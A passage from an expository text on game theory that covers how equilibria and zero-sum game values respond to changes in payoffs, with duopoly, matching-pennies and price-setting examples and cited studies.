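The two prices can have opposite signs. In one of Wolpert and Grana's examples, two people fish the same waters, and each person's utility falls as the other catches more. A patrol has probability θ of detecting anyone who exceeds the legal limit, and the penalty grows with the size of the catch. In one equilibrium at θ = 0.2, both exceed the limit. The direct effect of more patrols on each person is −2.38 per unit of θ, because detection becomes more likely. The strategic effect is +2.65, because the other person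 fishes less. Each would pay for more patrols if the other could see the payment, but would demand compensation for an increase that the other couldn't see.

### How far an equilibrium moves

Strong concavity limits how far one player's best response moves when utility changes, but in a game each player's move gives the others a reason to move too. When firm 1's cost falls by 0.3, its best response to any given output of firm 2 rises by 0.15. Firm 2 then cuts its output by half of that, 0.075, which leads firm 1 to add another 0.0375, and so on. Firm 1's increases add up to 0.15/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2, and firm 2's cuts add up to 0.1.

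A general bound needs a limit on how strongly players respond to each other. Let x be the list of all players' choices, and measure the distance between two such lists by the largest change in any one player's choice. Let B(x) list each player's best response to the others' choices in x, so x is an equilibrium when x = B(x). Suppose B is Lipschitz with constant L < 1. Then if the others' choices each change by at most d, a player's best response changes by at most Ld.

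Now let the utilities change, so that the best responses become B̃, and suppose that no best response shifts by more than s at any x. Let x be the old equilibrium, x̃ the new one, and D the distance between them. Passing through B(x̃),

D = |B̃(x̃) − B(x)| ≤ |B̃(x̃) − B(x̃)| + |B(x̃) − B(x)| ≤ s + LD.

Subtracting LD from both sides and dividing by 1 − L gives

D ≤ s/(1 − L).

In the duopoly, s = 0.15 and L = 0.5, so neither firm's output changes by more than 0.3. The larger of the two actual changes is 0.2. If firm 1's cost falls by 0.3 and firm 2's rises by 0.3, their outputs go to 4.3 and 3.7, and both changes equal the bound. If both costs fall by 0.3, the two responses partly cancel, and each output rises by only 0.1.

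When each player's utility is strongly concave in their own choice, the earlier bounds give s ≤ κ/μ and L ≤ β/μ, where β now measures how fast the others' choices change the slope of a player's utility. The bound becomes κ/(μ − β), which requires μ > β, so strong concavity alone is not enough. In the duopoly, κ = 0.3, μ = 2 and β = 1, which again gives 0.3.

*Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (2021), a paper on designing incentives for players in a game, gives a related bound that does not use L. Differentiating all the players' first-order conditions together gives the implicit function formula again, but the matrix now records how each player's choice affects every player's slope. For the duopoly, this matrix has −2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and the formula gives moves of 0.2 and −0.1. The bound divides the largest change in the slopes by the smallest factor by which the matrix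 can stretch a list of numbers. Here the matrix stretches least, by a factor of 1, when one firm's output rises and the other's falls equally, so the bound is again 0.3.

When L reaches 1, the bound disappears, and an arbitrarily small change in utility can move the equilibrium across the whole feasible set. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and want to match each other, with utility −(x₁ − x₂)² for both. Each player's best response equals the other's choice, so L = 1 and any two equal numbers form an equilibrium. If player 1 instead wants to be 0.001 above player 2, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 1, because from any lower pair player 1 moves up slightly and player 2 follows. If player 1 wants to be 0.001 below, both choose 0.

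Each player's utility in this game is strongly concave in their own choice, with μ = 2. If player 2 stayed at 0.5, player 1 would move by only 0.001 and would lose only 0.000001 in utility by not moving. The instability comes entirely from each player responding to the other's choice. With L = 0.99, there is still only one equilibrium, but a shift of 0.001 in both best responses can move it by 0.1. With L above 1, a game can have several separate equilibria, and a small change can eliminate the one the players were in.

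### Zero-sum games

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player and the column player each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always want to switch. In equilibrium, both players use mixed strategies, or mixes, which are probabilities of choosing each action. Each player shows heads half the time.

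The value V of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff that the row player can guarantee. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, it is also the lowest average payoff to which the column player can hold the row player. If each payoff changes by at most δ, the amount that any row mix guarantees changes by at most δ. The row player maximises this guarantee over a fixed set of mixes, so, as with a single chooser, V changes by at most δ and the old optimal mix guarantees at least the new value minus 2δ. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (2026) lists the underlying facts among the elementary properties of the value. One of them is that adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to V.

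This limit does not hold for games in general. In the duopoly, the cost cut of 0.3 directly adds at most 1.26 to firm 1's profit at any output up to 4.2, but its profit rises by 1.64 once firm 2 responds.

Zero-sum games escape the strategic effect because the column player is minimising the same payoff that the row player is maximising. That payoff is flat to first order in both players' adjustments. Write A for the table of payoffs, and let p\* and q\* be the players' optimal mixes. Add ε times another table C, and let p′ and q′ be optimal afterwards. Let C(p, q) be the average of C when the players use mixes p and q. Since the row player could have kept p\*, which guarantees V under the old payoffs, the new value is at least V + εC(p\*, q′). Since the column player could have kept q\*, it is at most V + εC(p′, q\*). If the optimal mixes are unique, p′ and q′ approach p\* and q\* as ε shrinks,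 and so

rate of change of the value = C(p\*, q\*).

Suppose the payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game change from A to A + εC, where ε is small. If each player has only one optimal mix under A, the value of the game changes at a rate equal to the expected payoff from C at those mixes. If there are several optimal mixes, the rate is the value of the game with payoffs C in which each player may use only mixes that were optimal under A. Mills proved this general version in 1956, as Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona explain in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game* (2024). Danskin's theorem is the case in which the column player has only one action.

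Suppose the prize when both pennies show heads rises from 1 to 1.1, and the column player pays the extra. Both coins show heads a quarter of the time, so the value of the game should rise by about 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The exact value with a prize of a is (a − 1)/(a + 3), which is about 0.0244 when a = 1.1.

Attia and colleagues extend Mills's formula to zero-sum games that move between states over time. They also show that the effect of a small change on a game's value can depend on whether one first shrinks the change or first makes the players more patient. In one example, a single player chooses between receiving 1 in every period and receiving nothing now but 1 + ε in every later period. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting is worthwhile only if ε is above about 0.0101, so the value has a slope of zero at ε = 0. If the player cares only about the long-run average, waiting is worthwhile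 for every positive ε, and the slope is 1.

### Whose mix moves

Wolpert and Grana work out a version of matching pennies in which a sponsor pays the row player's extra prize, so the column player's payoffs stay the same. When the row player's prize for two heads rises from 1 to 2, the row player still shows heads half the time, but the column player shows heads only 40 per cent of the time.

Each player's mix has to make the other indifferent, since a player who strictly preferred heads would never show tails. The column player's payoffs have not changed, so neither has the row player's mix. The row player now gains more when both show heads, and so is willing to mix only if the column player shows heads less often. If the column player shows heads with probability q, the row player gets 2q − (1 − q) from heads and (1 − q) − q from tails. These are equal at q = 0.4, which gives the row player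 an average payoff of 0.2.

The bounds from strong concavity do not apply here, because a player's expected utility is linear in their own mixing probabilities. A study that recorded only the row player's choices would find no change in those choices when the prize doubled.

The row player also would not pay for this larger prize if the column player couldn't see the purchase. If the column player expects the purchase and shows heads 40 per cent of the time, a row player who hasn't bought the larger prize can earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by always showing tails, the same as with the prize.

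Optimal mixes can also jump. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, gives a zero-sum game with four actions for each player and these payoffs to the row player:

| Row player's action | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | t | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −t | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so its value is 0 for every t. At t = 0, any mix of actions 1 and 2 that gives action 1 a probability from 1/3 to 2/3 is optimal. For any positive t, the only optimal mix puts probabilities 2/(3 + t), 1/(3 + t), t/(3 + t) and 0 on actions 1 to 4. When t is negative, actions 1 and 2 swap roles, as do actions 3 and 4. As t rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the optimal probability of action 1 jumps from about 0.33 to about 0.66. A player who still mixes actions 1 and 2 equally at t = 0.01 loses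 at most 0.005 on average.

Exact ties of this kind are rare in large games with random payoffs. Zhou proves that, when payoffs are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution with finite variance, the probability that either player has more than one optimal mix falls exponentially as the number of actions grows. A unique optimal mix can still change a lot when the payoffs are close to a tie.

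### Errors that spread and errors that cancel

Players' choices are strategic complements if a higher choice by one raises the others' best responses, and strategic substitutes if it lowers them. Outputs in the duopoly are strategic substitutes. Prices are often strategic complements, since a firm can charge more when its rivals do. The difference matters for Akerlof and Yellen's near-rational firms because a firm's private loss from keeping an old price depends on what the other firms do.

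Suppose many firms set prices, and a shock would raise every price by 1 per cent if all firms adjusted. Let each firm's best price change be (1 − r) × 1 per cent plus r times the average price change, where r lies between −1 and 1. Prices are complements if r is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Now let a fifth of the firms keep their old price. If the other firms change theirs by x per cent, the average change is 0.8x, so x = (1 − r) + 0.8rx, which gives

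x = (1 − r)/(1 − 0.8r).

The table shows the outcome, assuming that profit has the same curvature in a firm's own price for every r. A firm that keeps its old price loses an amount proportional to x².

| r | Average price change, per cent | Loss from keeping the old price, relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| −0.9 | 0.88 | 1.22 |

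With strong complements, the firms that adjust keep their prices close to those of the firms that do not, and the average price moves less than a third of the full amount. Each firm also loses less profit by keeping its old price, so more firms may do so. With substitutes, the adjusting firms change their prices more to make up for the others, and a firm loses more profit by keeping its old price.

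*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2008) compared the two cases in laboratory experiments on how prices adjust after a change in the money supply. Prices reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly when the subjects' choices were substitutes, but adjusted very slowly when the choices were complements, and the real effects were then relatively large.

Part of the difference came from the subjects' expectations about each other's prices, which were flexible and forward-looking under substitutes but adapted slowly to past prices under complements. They were also considerably more rational under substitutes. The table above assumes that a fifth of firms do not adjust, whatever the value of r, so it leaves out this further source of inertia.

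Substitutes dampen an error only when players err in the same direction. In the duopoly, if both firms overestimate their best output by 0.15, each ends up 0.1 above equilibrium. If one overestimates and the other underestimates by 0.15, the first ends up 0.3 above equilibrium and the second 0.3 below, so total output is unchanged.

The envelope formula also depends on players choosing optimally. Wolpert and Grana replace best responses in matching pennies with the softmax rule, under which players choose better actions more often but not always. A player's own adjustment then has a first-order effect on their payoff, which can be negative. If the row player's prize for two heads is below 1, their best response to the column player's mix would be to always show tails. A slightly larger prize leads them to show heads more often, and when the prize is low, this adjustment lowers their payoff.
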